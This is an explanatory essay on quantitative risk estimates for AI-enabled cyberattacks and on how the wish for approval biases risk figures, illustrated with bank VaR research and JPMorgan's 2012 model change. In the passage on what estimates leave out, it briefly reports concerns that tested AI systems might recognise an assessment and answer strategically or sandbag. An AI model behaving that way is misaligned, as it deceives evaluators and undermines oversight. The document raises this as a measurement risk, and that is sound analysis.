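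The human experts agreed more closely on probabilities than on the number of attackers, the number of attempts or the damage. Their disagreement about these quantities grew as the benchmark tasks got harder. The team also checked whether experts whose estimates were far from the group's average gave wider ranges, as they should if they recognize that they may be wrong. The correlation between an estimate's distance from the average and the width of its range averaged 0.38 and varied from 0.08 to 0.8, so some experts were outliers without seeming to know it. One expert's estimate for attacks with AI was a third of the baseline without AI, apparently because the expert overlooked the baseline.

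The team also ran the language model on the small-company ransomware scenario to compare its estimates with the human experts'. Its probabilities were within 6% of theirs on average, but its quantities were often lower, by up to 70%. These differences compound, and the experts' estimate of the total increase in risk was sometimes more than ten times the language model's. Nobody knows which is closer to the truth, but a developer that wants a low estimate would have a reason to prefer the language model besides its lower cost.

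In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI systems available in October 2025 increased the estimated risk, most of all for amateur phishing. The estimates were higher still for a hypothetical system that could solve every task in the two benchmarks. In some scenarios AI mostly raised the number of attacks, and in others the chance of success or the damage.

Estimated risk fell in the other two scenarios, espionage by states and ransomware against large companies. The explanation the language model generated was that AI tools might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But the ranges it generated were also narrower and more symmetric than the baseline's, which lowers the average even if the best guess stays the same. If the range for damage in the ransomware example shrank from $1–13 million to $3–5 million around the same best guess of $4 million, the average would fall from $5 million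 to $4 million. At least part of the drop in estimated risk is therefore probably an artifact of the narrower, more symmetric ranges.

Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. They are more confident in comparisons, such as which step of an attack AI helps most. The "current" estimates are out of date, since OpenAI's Astra reached the company's Critical threshold for cybersecurity eleven months later. Two simplifying assumptions push the estimates up: that attackers have full access to the AI system's dangerous abilities, and that defenders do not improve their defenses in response.

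### Bayesian networks and broad bands

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, January 2026) shares some authors with the workshop paper but proposes a different starting point. It proposes choosing a threshold first, such as AI changing attackers' methods faster than defenders can respond, and then estimating how likely it is that an AI system has crossed it. The paper uses a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each node is a variable with a probability for each of its possible states, and arrows show which variables influence which.

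SaferAI also uses Bayesian networks, mainly to combine the steps of one attack. Jackson and colleagues want to include the wider environment as well, such as the availability of AI tools and the quality of defenses. In their phishing example, the variables include how convincing AI-written messages are, how well AI selects and researches victims, and how many attacks it makes possible. The evidence for these variables can be concrete. In one experiment they cite, 54% of recipients clicked the link in messages from an automated AI system, compared with 12% for ordinary phishing. Messages by human experts had about the same click rate as the AI system's.

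A Bayesian network can represent a shared cause directly and update every related estimate when new evidence arrives. In the ransomware example, suppose the shared cause is the quality of companies' defenses, and weak and strong defenses are equally likely. With the AI model's help, an attacker's chance of breaking in is 0.9 if defenses are weak and 0.3 if they are strong. A security team now uses the AI model to attack a typical company and gets in. The probability that defenses are weak rises from 50% to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.3) = 75%, and the expected added harm rises from $320 million to about $477 million. An analyst who treated the errors as independent would revise only the first step and arrive at $156 million.

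The network is hard to fill in because a variable with four causes, each of which can take three values, needs a separate set of probabilities for each of 3⁴ = 81 combinations. Few experts could answer so many questions well. Some of the available data may also be biased. Jackson and colleagues point out that security companies may exaggerate threats to sell their products.

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) adapts a method from the nuclear and aerospace industries. Assessors place likelihood and severity in broad bands, each roughly an order of magnitude wide, instead of giving exact probabilities. To cover more kinds of harm, they work through a system's abilities, its knowledge, its means of acting on the world and the parts of society it could affect, and consider what could go wrong if each reached its highest plausible level. Wisakanto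 and colleagues prefer "a mediocre answer to the right question" to an excellent answer to the wrong one.

Bands reflect the uncertainty in these estimates better than single figures do. A band from $100 million to $1 billion would contain the estimate of $125 million, the estimate of $320 million with linked errors and the estimate of $250 million with a rare disaster. But an estimate of $98 million would fall into the band below, so small changes still matter near a boundary. Broad bands are also poor for judging improvements, because a safeguard that cut harm from $600 million to $300 million would not change the band.

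### Where the analyst has a choice

Each of these approaches requires choices that the evidence does not settle. The table below changes one choice at a time in the ransomware example, where the initial estimate is $125 million of added harm and the limit is $100 million.

| Choice | Possible change | Added harm a year |
|---|---|---|
| Which scenarios to include | Add a second, equally harmful scenario | $250 million |
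| How many steps to model | Add a fifth step with an 80% chance of success, with or without AI | $100 million |
| Which data to use for the baseline | Use records that put success without AI at 2.5% | $100 million |
| Which benchmarks to use and how hard to test | Credit the AI model with only half of each increase | $53 million |
| Which experts to ask | Put the last step at 0.22 with AI instead of 0.25 | $98 million |
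| Whether AI leads to more attempts | Raise attempts with AI to 1,200 | $170 million |
| How to estimate damage | Use the most likely value, not the average | $100 million |
| How well safeguards work | Assume that a fifth of attackers can't use the model | $100 million |
| How errors are related | Assume that all four move together | $320 million |
| Which summary to report | Give the median, with independent errors | $70 million |

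Modelers also choose the period, the kinds of harm to count, the shape of the distributions, how to combine experts' answers, whether to replace the experts with a language model, and when to update the estimate. SaferAI's cyber study counts only economic harm, so a death in a hospital whose computers fail counts only through its financial cost. The choice to count added harm rather than total harm also matters, because the total harm with the model is $225 million.

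An analyst could defend most of these changes in good faith, and some would improve the estimate. For example, the developer should take its safeguards into account if it has good evidence that they work. But a reader who sees only the final figure cannot tell which choices produced it.

### What the estimate leaves out

Most AI risk models cover only a small part of what could go wrong. Workshop participants suggested that many therefore give a lower bound on the total risk. If so, these models can justify refusing a release but not approving one. If the $100 million limit applies to all the harm an AI model adds, a sound estimate of $125 million from ransomware alone is enough to refuse the release. An estimate of $75 million would not be enough to approve it, because that figure leaves out fraud, espionage and every other kind of harm.

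However, calling an estimate a "lower bound" because it leaves out scenarios can be misleading. It is a lower bound only if the estimates for the scenarios it includes are not too high. SaferAI's may be too high, partly because they assume full access to dangerous abilities.

Better data may not solve this soon. Incident reports often don't record whether attackers used AI. The workshop paper by Jackson and colleagues adds that as attackers adopt AI for everyday work, it becomes harder to observe how successful they would be without it. Experiments that compare people with and without AI could still measure this, but they are expensive, and researchers can't run them on a state's intelligence service.

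AI systems are cheap and fast estimators, and human experts who understand both AI and the relevant threat are rare. But AI estimates reflect the systems' training data, and a model may share the blind spots of the model it is assessing. The workshop participants also worried that more capable systems might recognize when they are taking part in an assessment and answer strategically. An AI system being tested might also sandbag, or deliberately perform worse than it could. Murray and colleagues note in their method paper that this would lower the estimates in every scenario at once, so adding more scenarios would not help.

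### Numbers or words

Some workshop participants doubted that such poor data justify complicated models, which can give a "false sense of accuracy". Taleb's warning about false confidence in VaR applies here too. Small changes in uncertain inputs can reverse the conclusion, as the ransomware example shows. These doubts are hard to dismiss as hostility to risk models, since people who developed all three approaches above co-wrote the paper.

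But developers who reject numbers still have to decide whether to release their models, and in practice they describe the risk in words. Jackson and colleagues find that companies' thresholds for cyberattacks rely on terms such as "meaningful", "material" and "significant", usually without defining them. In the ransomware example, an assessor who wants to approve the release could say that the AI model provides modest help, because it adds at most ten percentage points to the chance of success at any step. An assessor who wants to refuse could say that the help is significant, because it more than doubles the number of successful attacks. Both descriptions are accurate, and the disagreement between the assessors is obvious only from the calculation.

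A few companies have used numbers in their thresholds. The AI company Magic refers to a tenfold reduction in the cost of certain attacks. In an early version of its framework, OpenAI proposed a threshold for systems that more than doubled the productivity of people carrying out cyberattacks. OpenAI later dropped it, and Jackson and colleagues could not establish why.

The strongest argument for quantitative forecasts is that they can be shown to be wrong. The method paper by Murray and colleagues gives the example of forecasting that AI will increase damage tenfold. If damage then stays the same, the forecasters have to explain why, whereas a forecast of a "significant" increase could fit almost any result. This advantage is limited because AI systems and defenses change at the same time, which makes it hard to tell what caused a rise or fall in attacks. A forecast about a catastrophe that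 has never happened may also go untested for decades.

Numerical estimates also let people compare AI risk with other dangers. The US Federal Aviation Administration requires that failures which would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and land safely occur less than once in a billion flight hours. A qualitative threshold such as "meaningful uplift" can't be compared with that standard. When two experts disagree about an overall estimate, they can also look for the step where their numbers differ. If one thinks the final step of the ransomware attack has a 25% chance of success and the other thinks 22%, they can investigate that step next.

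Estimating the harm is therefore easier to justify than trusting the result to the nearest million. For the ransomware example, a developer could report that added harm is probably between $10 million and $600 million a year, list the choices that affect the estimate most, and give figures for both linked and independent errors. This range would be less convenient than a single figure of $125 million, because the limit lies inside it, but readers would be less likely to mistake it for a measurement.

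No calculation can determine whether $100 million is the right limit. Jackson and colleagues describe this as a question for society and note that the people exposed to AI-enabled attacks mostly did not choose the risk.

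## Detecting the effect of the wish to approve

The developer in the ransomware example has an estimate of $125 million a year in added harm and a limit of $100 million. To release its model as planned, it needs an estimate at least 20% lower. Wanting a lower figure can affect the estimate in three ways: people can deliberately understate the harm, favor defensible assumptions that lower the estimate, or select a lower figure from several honest estimates.

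### From the wish to the number

Deliberate shading is the simplest case. The assessors believe the figure is $125 million but report $95 million. Because they know the reported figure is false, evidence of their real estimate often remains, perhaps in an early draft or in a business decision that makes sense only if the risk is higher. Shading also requires people to lie, and a team that does it has to trust every member to keep quiet.

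Motivated choice requires no lie. The assessors consider each uncertain input separately and settle on the lower of two values that they could defend.

| Assumption | Added harm a year |
|---|---|
| Initial estimate | $125 million |
| Cut attempts from 1,000 to 900 | $112.5 million |
| Also cut the average damage from $5 million to $4.5 million | $101 million |
| Also cut the chance of the last step with the model from 0.25 to 0.24 | $94 million |

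The last row is 900 × (0.6 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.24 − 0.02) × $4.5 million. It is below the limit, so the developer can release the model.

No single change would have been enough, and it would be hard to call any of them unreasonable. To get the lower damage figure, the assessors only have to decide that the most expensive plausible attack costs $10 million instead of $13 million. But they could have moved each input the same distance the other way. With 1,100 attempts, $5.5 million of damage and a 0.26 chance of completing the last step, the added harm is $162 million. If the evidence supports both sets of inputs equally well, it doesn't show that the model is within the limit.

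Selection can bias an estimate even if every assessor is neutral. Suppose the developer draws up five release plans, with different customers and safeguards, and a separate team estimates the harm from each. All five plans would cause the same harm, and the leadership picks the one with the lowest estimate. Each team's estimate is unbiased on a logarithmic scale, so it is as likely to be three times too high as three times too low. Its standard deviation is half an order of magnitude, a factor of about 3.2.

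The lowest of five independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.16 standard deviations below the mean. Here that is 0.58 orders of magnitude, so the estimate for the chosen plan is typically too low by a factor of about 3.8 (10^0.58), even though all five teams did honest work.

If the true harm is $300 million a year, one team has a 17% chance of producing an estimate below the $100 million limit. With five teams, the chance that at least one does so is 61%. The developer can remove this bias by asking a new team to assess the chosen plan from scratch. If that estimate must also be below the limit, the chance of a wrong approval falls to about 10%.

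The same arithmetic applies if five teams assess a single plan and the developer uses the lowest result. The developer should instead use the median, which would fall below the limit only about 4% of the time.

An outsider who sees only the final estimate can't tell whether any of these things happened. Economists who study banks have faced the same problem, and they address it by looking for cases in which the gain from a low estimate varies but an honest estimate should not.

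### Exceptions at banks short of capital

A riskier portfolio has a higher VaR, but a correct VaR produces exceptions equally often at every bank. A bank short of capital should therefore have no more exceptions than any other bank. But it gains more from reporting a low VaR, because raising new capital is expensive for a weak bank.

Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The strategic under-reporting of bank risk*, tested this on 16 large commercial banks from the United States, Canada and Europe. Their data contain 497 observations from 2002 to 2013, each covering one bank in one quarter.

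| Period | Exceptions per bank-quarter |
|---|---|
| Expected from a correct VaR | 0.63 |
| 2002–2006 | 0.09 |
| 2007–2009 | 1.52 |
| 2010–2013 | 0.15 |

The average over the whole period is 0.54, so someone who checked only that figure would have concluded that the models were about right. The calm years also complicate the interpretation, because having so few exceptions suggests that banks were overstating their risk then.

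The crisis would have caused many exceptions even at honest banks. Begley and colleagues therefore compared each bank with its own average and with other banks in the same quarter, which removes the effects of lasting differences in skill and of shocks that hit every bank. When a bank's equity (its shareholders' money as a share of its assets) was one standard deviation lower at the start of a quarter, the bank had 1.17 more exceptions during that quarter.

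They estimate, under simplifying assumptions, that this corresponds to a VaR about 20% too low. The bank with the $100 million portfolio would report a VaR of roughly $1.8 million instead of $2.3 million and need about $4.4 million less capital. The effect of low equity was almost twice as large after a bank's share price had fallen by at least 5%. In the quarter after the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed, equity one standard deviation lower was associated with 4.35 more exceptions.

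Honest error could explain some of this. A bank that misjudged the mortgage market could lose equity and then have many exceptions because of the same mistake. To separate this from the approval incentive, Begley and colleagues used the fact that supervisors impose extra scrutiny, and usually a higher capital requirement, after a fifth exception within a year. A bank with few recent exceptions has a strong reason to stay below five. A bank with four in the past three quarters will probably reach five anyway, so it has less to lose from reporting a low VaR. The quality of a bank's model, however, should not change abruptly between three past exceptions and four.

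Banks with up to three exceptions in the past three quarters averaged 0.28 exceptions in the next quarter, while banks with four to eight averaged 2.38. When Begley and colleagues compared only banks with two or three exceptions and banks with four to seven, the averages were 0.50 and 2.48.

This test is clever but less decisive than it looks. Begley and colleagues found that equity mattered more in the group with four to eight exceptions, as their explanation predicts, but that group has only 24 of the 445 observations, so the estimate is imprecise. Exceptions also come in clusters, because a model that has not adjusted to a jump in volatility can fail for several quarters in a row. Begley and colleagues report that low equity still predicts exceptions when they control for past ones, which reduces this concern.

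When market volatility rises, a bank's VaR should rise too, but Begley and colleagues found that it rose less at banks with low equity. This is consistent with those banks lowering their VaR by choosing favorable volatility figures for the model, although the researchers could not see those figures.

### Tests on padded profits

A count of exceptions is only as reliable as the daily profit figures used to produce it. To test its VaR properly, a bank has to calculate how much the positions it held at the end of one day gained or lost the next day, and leave out everything else it earned. If the positions lose $2.5 million on a day when VaR is $2.3 million, that day is an exception. But if the bank includes $400,000 of customer fees, the loss shrinks to $2.1 million and the day no longer counts as one.

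Frésard, Pérignon and Wilhelmsson (2010), in *The Pernicious Effects of Contaminated Data in Risk Management*, looked for this practice in the annual reports of the 200 largest US and international commercial banks. Fewer than 6% reported testing their models on clean data between 2005 and 2008. The others used data that included fees, revenue from trades made during the day, or both.

| Average result | Clean data | Data with fees and same-day trading |
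|---|---|---|
| Days with a loss each year | 122 | 65 |
| Exceptions each year | 6.12 | 2.14 |
| Models with more than four exceptions in a year | 23.5% | 10.8% |

A correct model would have about 2.5 exceptions a year. The banks with clean data had more than twice that many, while the banks with padded profits appeared to have slightly cautious models. Padding may also help explain why Begley and colleagues found so few exceptions in the calm years.

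Padding does not always help the bank, because trading during the day can add losses as well as profits. The Spanish bank La Caixa published both versions of its test. In 2007 it had eight exceptions with clean data and three with padded data, but in 2008 it had five with clean data and nine with padded data.

None of this required dishonesty, since US rules at the time used the padded figure to define an exception. When regulators proposed switching to clean data in 2006, most of the leading US banks agreed that it made more sense but said it would be extremely burdensome. Frésard and colleagues did not test whether banks with more to gain were more likely to pad their profits, so their study shows that the test was flattering but does not establish a motive.

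The comparison also depends on what banks chose to disclose. Banks that used clean data tended to be larger and were more often European. The difference in exceptions remained after Frésard and colleagues accounted for bank size, country and year.

### Several estimates for the same borrower

Exceptions are useful because trading losses appear the next day. When harm takes longer to appear, a researcher can compare different people's estimates of the same risk.

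Bank loans make it possible to detect this effect. Under international rules known as Basel II, large banks may calculate how much capital a loan requires using their own estimates of the borrower's probability of default, which is the chance that the borrower fails to pay within a year. That probability depends on the borrower and not on the bank, so all banks should arrive at similar figures for the same borrower.

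In *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, Plosser and Santos (2014) studied syndicated loans, which several banks share. They took the risk estimates that 15 large banks reported to US regulators between 2010 and 2013 and compared each with the median for the same loan. On average, one bank's estimates were 25% below the median and another's were 69% above it.

Banks with less capital tended to report lower risk. A bank whose capital ratio was one percentage point lower reported default probabilities about 0.07 percentage points lower, a tenth of the typical 0.7%. Across whole loan portfolios, the gap between banks with low and high capital was as large as one percentage point.

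Plosser and Santos considered several innocent explanations:

- Weak banks might be bad at estimating. But that should cause errors in both directions, not consistently low estimates.
- They might be more comfortable with risk. But the pattern also appears when a bank is compared with itself as its capital changes.
- They might join only the loans that they consider unusually safe. But the effect was even larger among the banks that arranged new loans, which have other reasons to take part.

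The effect was also stronger for private companies, where less public information leaves more room for judgment. Risk estimates from banks with little capital were worse at explaining the interest rates those banks charged, which suggests that the banks set rates using information they had left out of their estimates.

This method cannot detect a bias that all the banks share, because it compares each bank with the group's median. If every bank lowered its estimates by 30%, the comparison would not show it. Some banks in the sample were also still in a trial period, so their estimates did not yet determine their capital. Plosser and Santos warn that formal comparisons may lead banks to report what they expect other banks to report.

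In *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021) could check banks' estimates of default probability against actual defaults. Germany introduced the Basel II rules in 2007, but supervisors approved the banks' models one group of loans at a time. For several years, a company could therefore borrow from two banks that both estimated its probability of default, even though only one of the estimates affected a bank's capital requirement.

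For the same company in the same year, the estimate was 22% to 29% lower when it affected the bank's capital requirement. The 2008 to 2012 totals for the 45 banks that used the new system are consistent with this.

| | Estimate sets the capital requirement | Estimate does not set it yet |
|---|---|---|
| Average estimated probability of default | 1.8% | 2.6% |
| Actual default rate, lowest and highest year | 2.1% to 3.0% | 1.9% to 2.6% |
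| Average interest rate | 8.8% | 7.9% |

Banks charged higher interest rates on the loans they reported as safer, which is hard to explain if they believed their own estimates. Behn and colleagues calculate that using actual default rates instead of those estimates would have raised the capital requirement for the unsecured part of these loans by €34.7 billion, or 76%.

Crude shading does not fit all the evidence, however. Banks did not significantly lower their estimates when existing loans moved to the new system. But the shortfall in their 2010 estimates was about one percentage point larger for loans made in the year after the reform than for loans made in the year before it. Behn and colleagues suggest that banks may have stopped recording unfavorable impressions that are hard to verify, such as doubts about a company's management. They say their paper is not about outright fraud.

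Selection could also have contributed. Banks proposed the order in which their loans moved to the new system, and may have started with models that happened to be optimistic. Low estimates would then have ended up where they saved capital, without anyone changing them. Behn and colleagues think the supervisors' checks made this difficult. The interest rates are also imperfect evidence, because Behn and colleagues had to infer them from payment records and could do so for only a small share of the loans. The rates can also reflect things other than default risk, such as how easily the borrower could get a loan elsewhere.

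The two loan studies differ on where the bias was largest. Behn and colleagues found it among the safest borrowers. In the quarter of loans with the lowest estimates, the average estimate was 0.06%, but the actual default rate was 0.53%. Plosser and Santos found that a bank's capital mattered more for riskier borrowers.

Both studies attribute their results to the approval incentive. A given cut in the estimate saves more capital on a safe loan, which is a reason to lower the estimates for safe loans. But saving the same amount on a risky loan takes a larger cut, which is a reason to cut those estimates by more. Because the incentive could explain either pattern, finding one of them gives it little support. Both studies also found lower estimates at banks with less capital, which is stronger evidence.

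### Settings that lower the estimate

These studies infer motivated choice from its results. In *Strategic Risk-Modelling by Banks*, Mariathasan, Merrouche and Sizova examined the choices directly, using the public reports of 17 large banks from 2002 to 2019 to record three settings of each bank's VaR model. The table applies their most cautious estimates to the bank with a VaR of $2.3 million.

| Setting | Effect on VaR | New VaR |
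|---|---|---|
| Generate random market scenarios instead of relying only on past ones | +10% | $2.5 million |
| Scale up a one-day VaR instead of calculating a ten-day VaR directly | +13% | $2.6 million |
| Use more than the required one year of data | +50% | $3.5 million |

Banks with low equity were on average about 30% less likely to choose the settings that gave a higher VaR. Outside crises, the settings that gave a lower VaR rarely led to enough exceptions for a penalty, so a bank could save capital for years before a test exposed the problem. In the version accepted for publication, Merrouche, Mariathasan and Sizova (2026) add that banks with a softer simulation method had more market risk but reported less.

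Almost no bank changed the length of its data during the study, so the 50% figure comes from comparing different banks, which may differ in other ways. More data did not clearly make the models better. Banks that used more than a year of data had about 38% more exceptions, mostly because of the crisis, when older data came from calmer markets. So a bank could have had a good reason to prefer recent data.

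Mariathasan and colleagues also collected 252 changes to risk models that supervisors had approved. About 60% lowered the bank's capital requirement. If changes were independent and equally likely to go either way, a split this uneven would occur only about once in a thousand times. But even an honest bank has more reason to pay for an improvement that lowers its requirement than for one that raises it. This is another case of selection, in which each change may be a real improvement but the requirement still drifts downward because the bank doesn't make the improvements that would raise it.

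Banks with low equity were 12 to 14 percentage points less likely to adopt a stricter model with their supervisor's approval, but no more likely to adopt a looser one. Mariathasan and colleagues suspect that supervisors rejected some of the looser models. They could not confirm this because the banks reported only approved changes.

### Signs a reviewer can look for

The researchers could detect bias because they had hundreds or thousands of estimates. Bias is much harder to detect for a reviewer who has a single AI risk estimate. Suppose that an assessor who wants approval lowers an estimate by 25%, about as much as the German banks did, and that a neutral assessor estimates the same risk. If each estimate also has an independent random error of half an order of magnitude, the gap between the two has a standard deviation of about 0.71 orders of magnitude, while the bias shifts it by only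 0.125. The reviewer would need about 130 such pairs for the average gap to be twice its standard error.

A second estimate is still useful for finding mistakes, but it can't show that the first assessors were biased. How they reached their figure is more informative.

| Sign | Possible innocent explanation | What to request |
|---|---|---|
| The estimate is just below the limit | Some honest estimates will be | Earlier versions, with dates |
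| Most changes lowered the estimate | The first version was deliberately cautious | A log of each change, its effect and the reason for it |
| The assessors rechecked a result above the limit but not one below it | The first result contained an obvious error | The same checks on the lower result |
| The report gives only one of several estimates | The others had known faults | All of them, and when the assessors rejected each |
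| A test counts gains that the model does not cover | The rules allow it | The result without those gains |
| Other decisions imply a higher risk | They cover different harms | Both sets of assumptions, side by side |
| Estimates fall when approval matters more | The risk really fell | The new evidence |

Looking for other decisions that use the same quantities is worth the effort, because people tend to be more careful with figures they rely on themselves. The interest rates the German banks charged reflected a risk that their reported estimates did not. An AI developer might assume 900 ransomware attempts a year in its risk estimate but 1,200 when planning how many security staff to hire. One of these figures is probably wrong, and the reviewer can ask why they differ.

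Comparisons with other organizations also help, as long as reviewers don't stop when the result looks normal. The European Banking Authority, an EU regulator, still compares banks' default estimates with one another and with actual default rates (EBA, 2026). But Mariathasan and colleagues found that banks' modeling choices have been converging, so an estimate close to everyone else's may only mean that everyone has made the same convenient assumption.

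In the ransomware example, a reviewer who receives the log would see three changes that each lowered the estimate, taking it from $125 million to $94 million. This is suspicious but proves little, since three honest changes would all lower the estimate one time in eight if each were equally likely to raise or lower it. The reviewer should ask when the assessors made the changes and what evidence prompted them. If new incident reports showed fewer attacks, and the assessors had committed to using those reports before they saw the effect on the total, the cut to 900 attempts is probably justified. If the assessors began to doubt the figure of 1,000 only after the estimate came out above the limit, they should have to explain why 900 is more likely than 1,100. If they can't, they should report the full range from $94 million to $162 million, which doesn't settle whether the model is within the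 limit.

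## Reviewing a change of risk model at JPMorgan in 2012

In January 2012 a unit of the US bank JPMorgan Chase exceeded its VaR limit. It got back under the limit by switching to a new VaR model, bought more of the same assets, and lost at least $6.2 billion. The failures of 2007 and 2008 were already well known, and in April 2011 US regulators had issued guidance on validation, the checking of a risk model by people who did not build it. JPMorgan's validators approved the new model. The case is therefore a test of some of the remedies that followed the crisis.

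The JPMorgan case also provides evidence the studies of bank data could not provide, because a Senate investigation obtained the bank's internal emails. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' hearing record, *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013), lists many of them. Senator Carl Levin, who led the investigation, summarized its findings in a 2013 letter to regulators from the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs.

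### An order to cut measured risk

JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office invested the bank's spare deposits. Its London traders also ran a portfolio of credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on how likely companies are to repay their debts. The portfolio's face value grew from $4 billion at the start of 2011 to $51 billion by the end of that year.

In late 2011 senior managers told the office to reduce its risk-weighted assets, a total that counts riskier assets more heavily. A bank's capital requirement is a percentage of this total. Ina Drew, who headed the office, told colleagues that the bank wanted regulators to accept a larger share buyback.

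The office estimated that selling enough derivatives to cut risk-weighted assets by $10 billion would cost about $500 million. Changing the models was far cheaper. In December, Javier Martin-Artajo, who supervised the traders, proposed a $13 billion reduction, of which $7 billion would come from changes to three risk models and $2 billion from changes to the derivatives the office held.

A presentation the next month put the portfolio's risk-weighted assets at $40.3 billion under the bank's standard model and $20.9 billion under the office's own model. If the capital requirement were 10%, using the lower figure would free about $1.9 billion of capital without selling any derivatives. Patrick Hagan, the analyst who supplied the lower figure, later told investigators it was "not realistic" because the bank might not adopt his changes.

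The traders also bought derivatives that they expected to rise in value when their existing ones fell. They hoped to lower measured risk without selling at bad prices. Instead, the portfolio tripled to $157 billion by the end of March and became riskier.

### Four days over the limit

The office used a one-day 95% VaR, the loss it should exceed on one trading day in twenty. The office's VaR limit was $95 million, and the limit for the whole bank was $125 million. In January the growing portfolio pushed both the office's VaR and the bank's over their limits for four days in a row.

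Under JPMorgan's rules, a unit over its limit had to start reducing its exposure immediately unless everyone responsible for the limit approved an exception. Senior managers approved one, temporarily raising the bank's limit to $140 million. The office expected to have a new VaR model before the exception ran out.

That model was the first VaR model Hagan had built. He worked for the office whose risk it would measure, and Martin-Artajo had asked him for a model that gave lower figures. Some of the pressure on the validators came from people in charge of controlling risk. On January 20 Irvin Goldman, the office's new chief risk officer, sent the bank's chief risk officer an email about the plan that included the phrase "keep the pressure on our friends in Model Validation".

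On January 26 the office's official VaR was above $115 million. A colleague estimated in an email that the new model would reduce it to about $76 million, and added, "Limit issues should therefore cease beginning from Monday."

The validators approved the model although they still had questions about how it worked and how the office would run it. On the model's first day in use, the portfolio's VaR fell by 50%. The office had forecast a 44% fall, using data from January 18. Changes in the traders' positions since then might explain the difference, but the larger fall was a good reason to check the model again.

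The traders could now buy billions of dollars of additional derivatives. Under the old model, the larger portfolio would have breached both limits. GlobalCapital's *Trust is the first casualty of VaR* reports that JPMorgan first published a VaR of $67 million for the first quarter of 2012 and later restated it as $129 million using the old method.

### A sum in place of an average

JPMorgan went back to the old model in May and later acknowledged that the new one had run on spreadsheets, with staff typing in trading data by hand. According to Treasury & Risk's *Spreadsheet Snags* (2013), JPMorgan reported in its review of the loss that one spreadsheet contained a formula error that lowered VaR. Forensic Legibility's *Case 088* explains that the formula divided by the sum of two numbers instead of their average, as Hagan had intended.

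If a rate rises from 2.0% to 2.2%, the average of the two is 2.1%, so the relative change is 0.2 / 2.1, or about 9.5%. Dividing by their sum, 4.2%, instead gives about 4.8%. The sum of two numbers is always twice their average, so the formula halved every relative change, and therefore the volatility.

If a portfolio's whole VaR depended on that volatility, the typing error alone would cut the VaR by about half. Hagan had also designed the model to give a lower figure than the old one, so nobody could tell from the total how much of the fall came from his design and how much from the error.

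A test with made-up data would have exposed the error in minutes. If every rate in the test had risen by 10%, the model should have calculated a change of about 10%, but it would have calculated about 5%.

*Case 088* mentions a dispute about whether the error was deliberate. An honest mistake is enough to explain what happened, because everyone involved expected the new VaR to be much lower. If the error had doubled VaR instead, the office would probably have searched the spreadsheet until it found the cause.

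### The $6.3 billion warning

JPMorgan also had a comprehensive risk measure, which estimated how much a portfolio could lose during a year of severe market stress, at a 99% confidence level. At the end of February it put the office's potential loss at $6.3 billion, more than four times the estimate seven weeks earlier. Peter Weiland, a senior risk manager in the office, called the result "garbage". The head of the bank's quantitative research group replied that the office had added $33 billion of derivatives in those seven weeks.

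The final loss of $6.2 billion is better evidence that this measure's figure of $6.3 billion was too low than that it was exactly right. If the figure was correct, a loss of that size should have been very unlikely even in a year of severe stress, and credit markets in 2012 were fairly calm. Levin nevertheless treats the loss as proof that the measure was accurate, and Weiland agreed at the hearing that it had been.

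The warning was still useful because it came before some of the traders' largest purchases, which they made in the second half of March. Even a risk manager who doubted the figure could ask why it had quadrupled while VaR had halved.

The office tried to lower this measure as well. One email in March read, "We need to win on the methodology". Early that month, Martin-Artajo proposed doing to the measure what the office had already done to VaR. Hagan then suggested dividing the derivatives between two trading books, which had different capital formulas, in whatever way produced the lowest requirement. He thought this was legitimate because, he wrote, the rules had "too many arbitrary factors of three" to reflect the bank's risks rationally. Colleagues told him not to put such ideas in writing, and the bank's analysts then helped him find a favorable split.

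Drew stopped new trades on March 23, but the portfolio continued to lose money for the rest of the year.

### Was the old model too cautious?

The office had a reasonable case for changing its model. Hagan started work on the new model in the early summer of 2011, months before the breach, so the office did not invent it to get around the breach. JPMorgan said the purpose was to comply with new international capital rules. Institutional Investor's *J.P. Morgan's Trading Debacle* reports that Jamie Dimon, the bank's chief executive, also said in May 2012 that the bank was constantly updating its models to improve them.

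Several people in the office sincerely thought the old VaR was too high. Their evidence was that the old model had produced no exceptions over the previous year, when a correct 95% VaR should produce about 12 in 250 trading days. If the days were independent, the chance of a correct model producing none would be 0.95²⁵⁰, about 1 in 370,000. The old VaR was almost certainly too high for that year's conditions.

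A year without exceptions (days with losses above VaR) does not show that VaR is too high for the next year. Bad days come in clusters, so a model can be right on average and still go through a calm year without an exception. Suppose that four years in five are calm, with exceptions on 0.5% of days, and that the fifth is turbulent, with exceptions on 23% of days. The long-run average is 5%, which is correct for a 95% VaR, but a calm year has a 29% chance of containing no exceptions (0.995²⁵⁰). On these assumptions, a year without exceptions is not unusual, and a bank that responds to one by halving its VaR will be badly exposed when the turbulent year arrives.

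The portfolio had changed too. For much of 2011 it was a small fraction of the size it reached in 2012, and large positions are harder to sell quickly. By April 2012 the office's position in a single credit index was $82 billion, equal to 10 to 15 days of all trading in that index. Neither a one-day VaR nor a year of results from a much smaller portfolio is much use for judging the risk of a position that would take weeks to sell.

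The record of exceptions also depended on the traders' own valuations. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations lists a document that gives two figures for the portfolio's loss on April 10, 2012, $5.7 million and $394.7 million. With a VaR of $129 million, only the larger loss would count as an exception. JPMorgan later added $660 million to the portfolio's first-quarter losses after finding that the traders had overvalued their holdings. These valuations came after the clean year and don't prove that its results were wrong, but they show that a count of exceptions can miss losses when traders overvalue their holdings.

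Even a reliable record would have shown only that the old VaR was too high, not that the correct figure was half as large.

The early start is not a complete defense either. Martin-Artajo wanted lower figures from the beginning. Hagan told investigators he was under pressure to finish one version of the model quickly, and he finished it in two months. The breach then gave the office a reason to rush the approval.

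The old model was not especially good. On its worst day, the portfolio lost $570 million, more than four times the restated VaR. But the bank had set its limits while using that model, and those limits would have stopped the portfolio from growing in January.

### Validators who could be ignored

After the loss, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, the bank's main regulator, examined how JPMorgan approved its VaR models. It found that the bank was using 40 models its validators had rejected. The Chief Investment Office's older model for calculating capital had run for years without approval because its developers never supplied the documents the validators requested. The validators did not tell senior management. The regulator concluded that the validators could not provide effective challenge, which is critical review by people with the competence, independence and standing to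 get a model changed.

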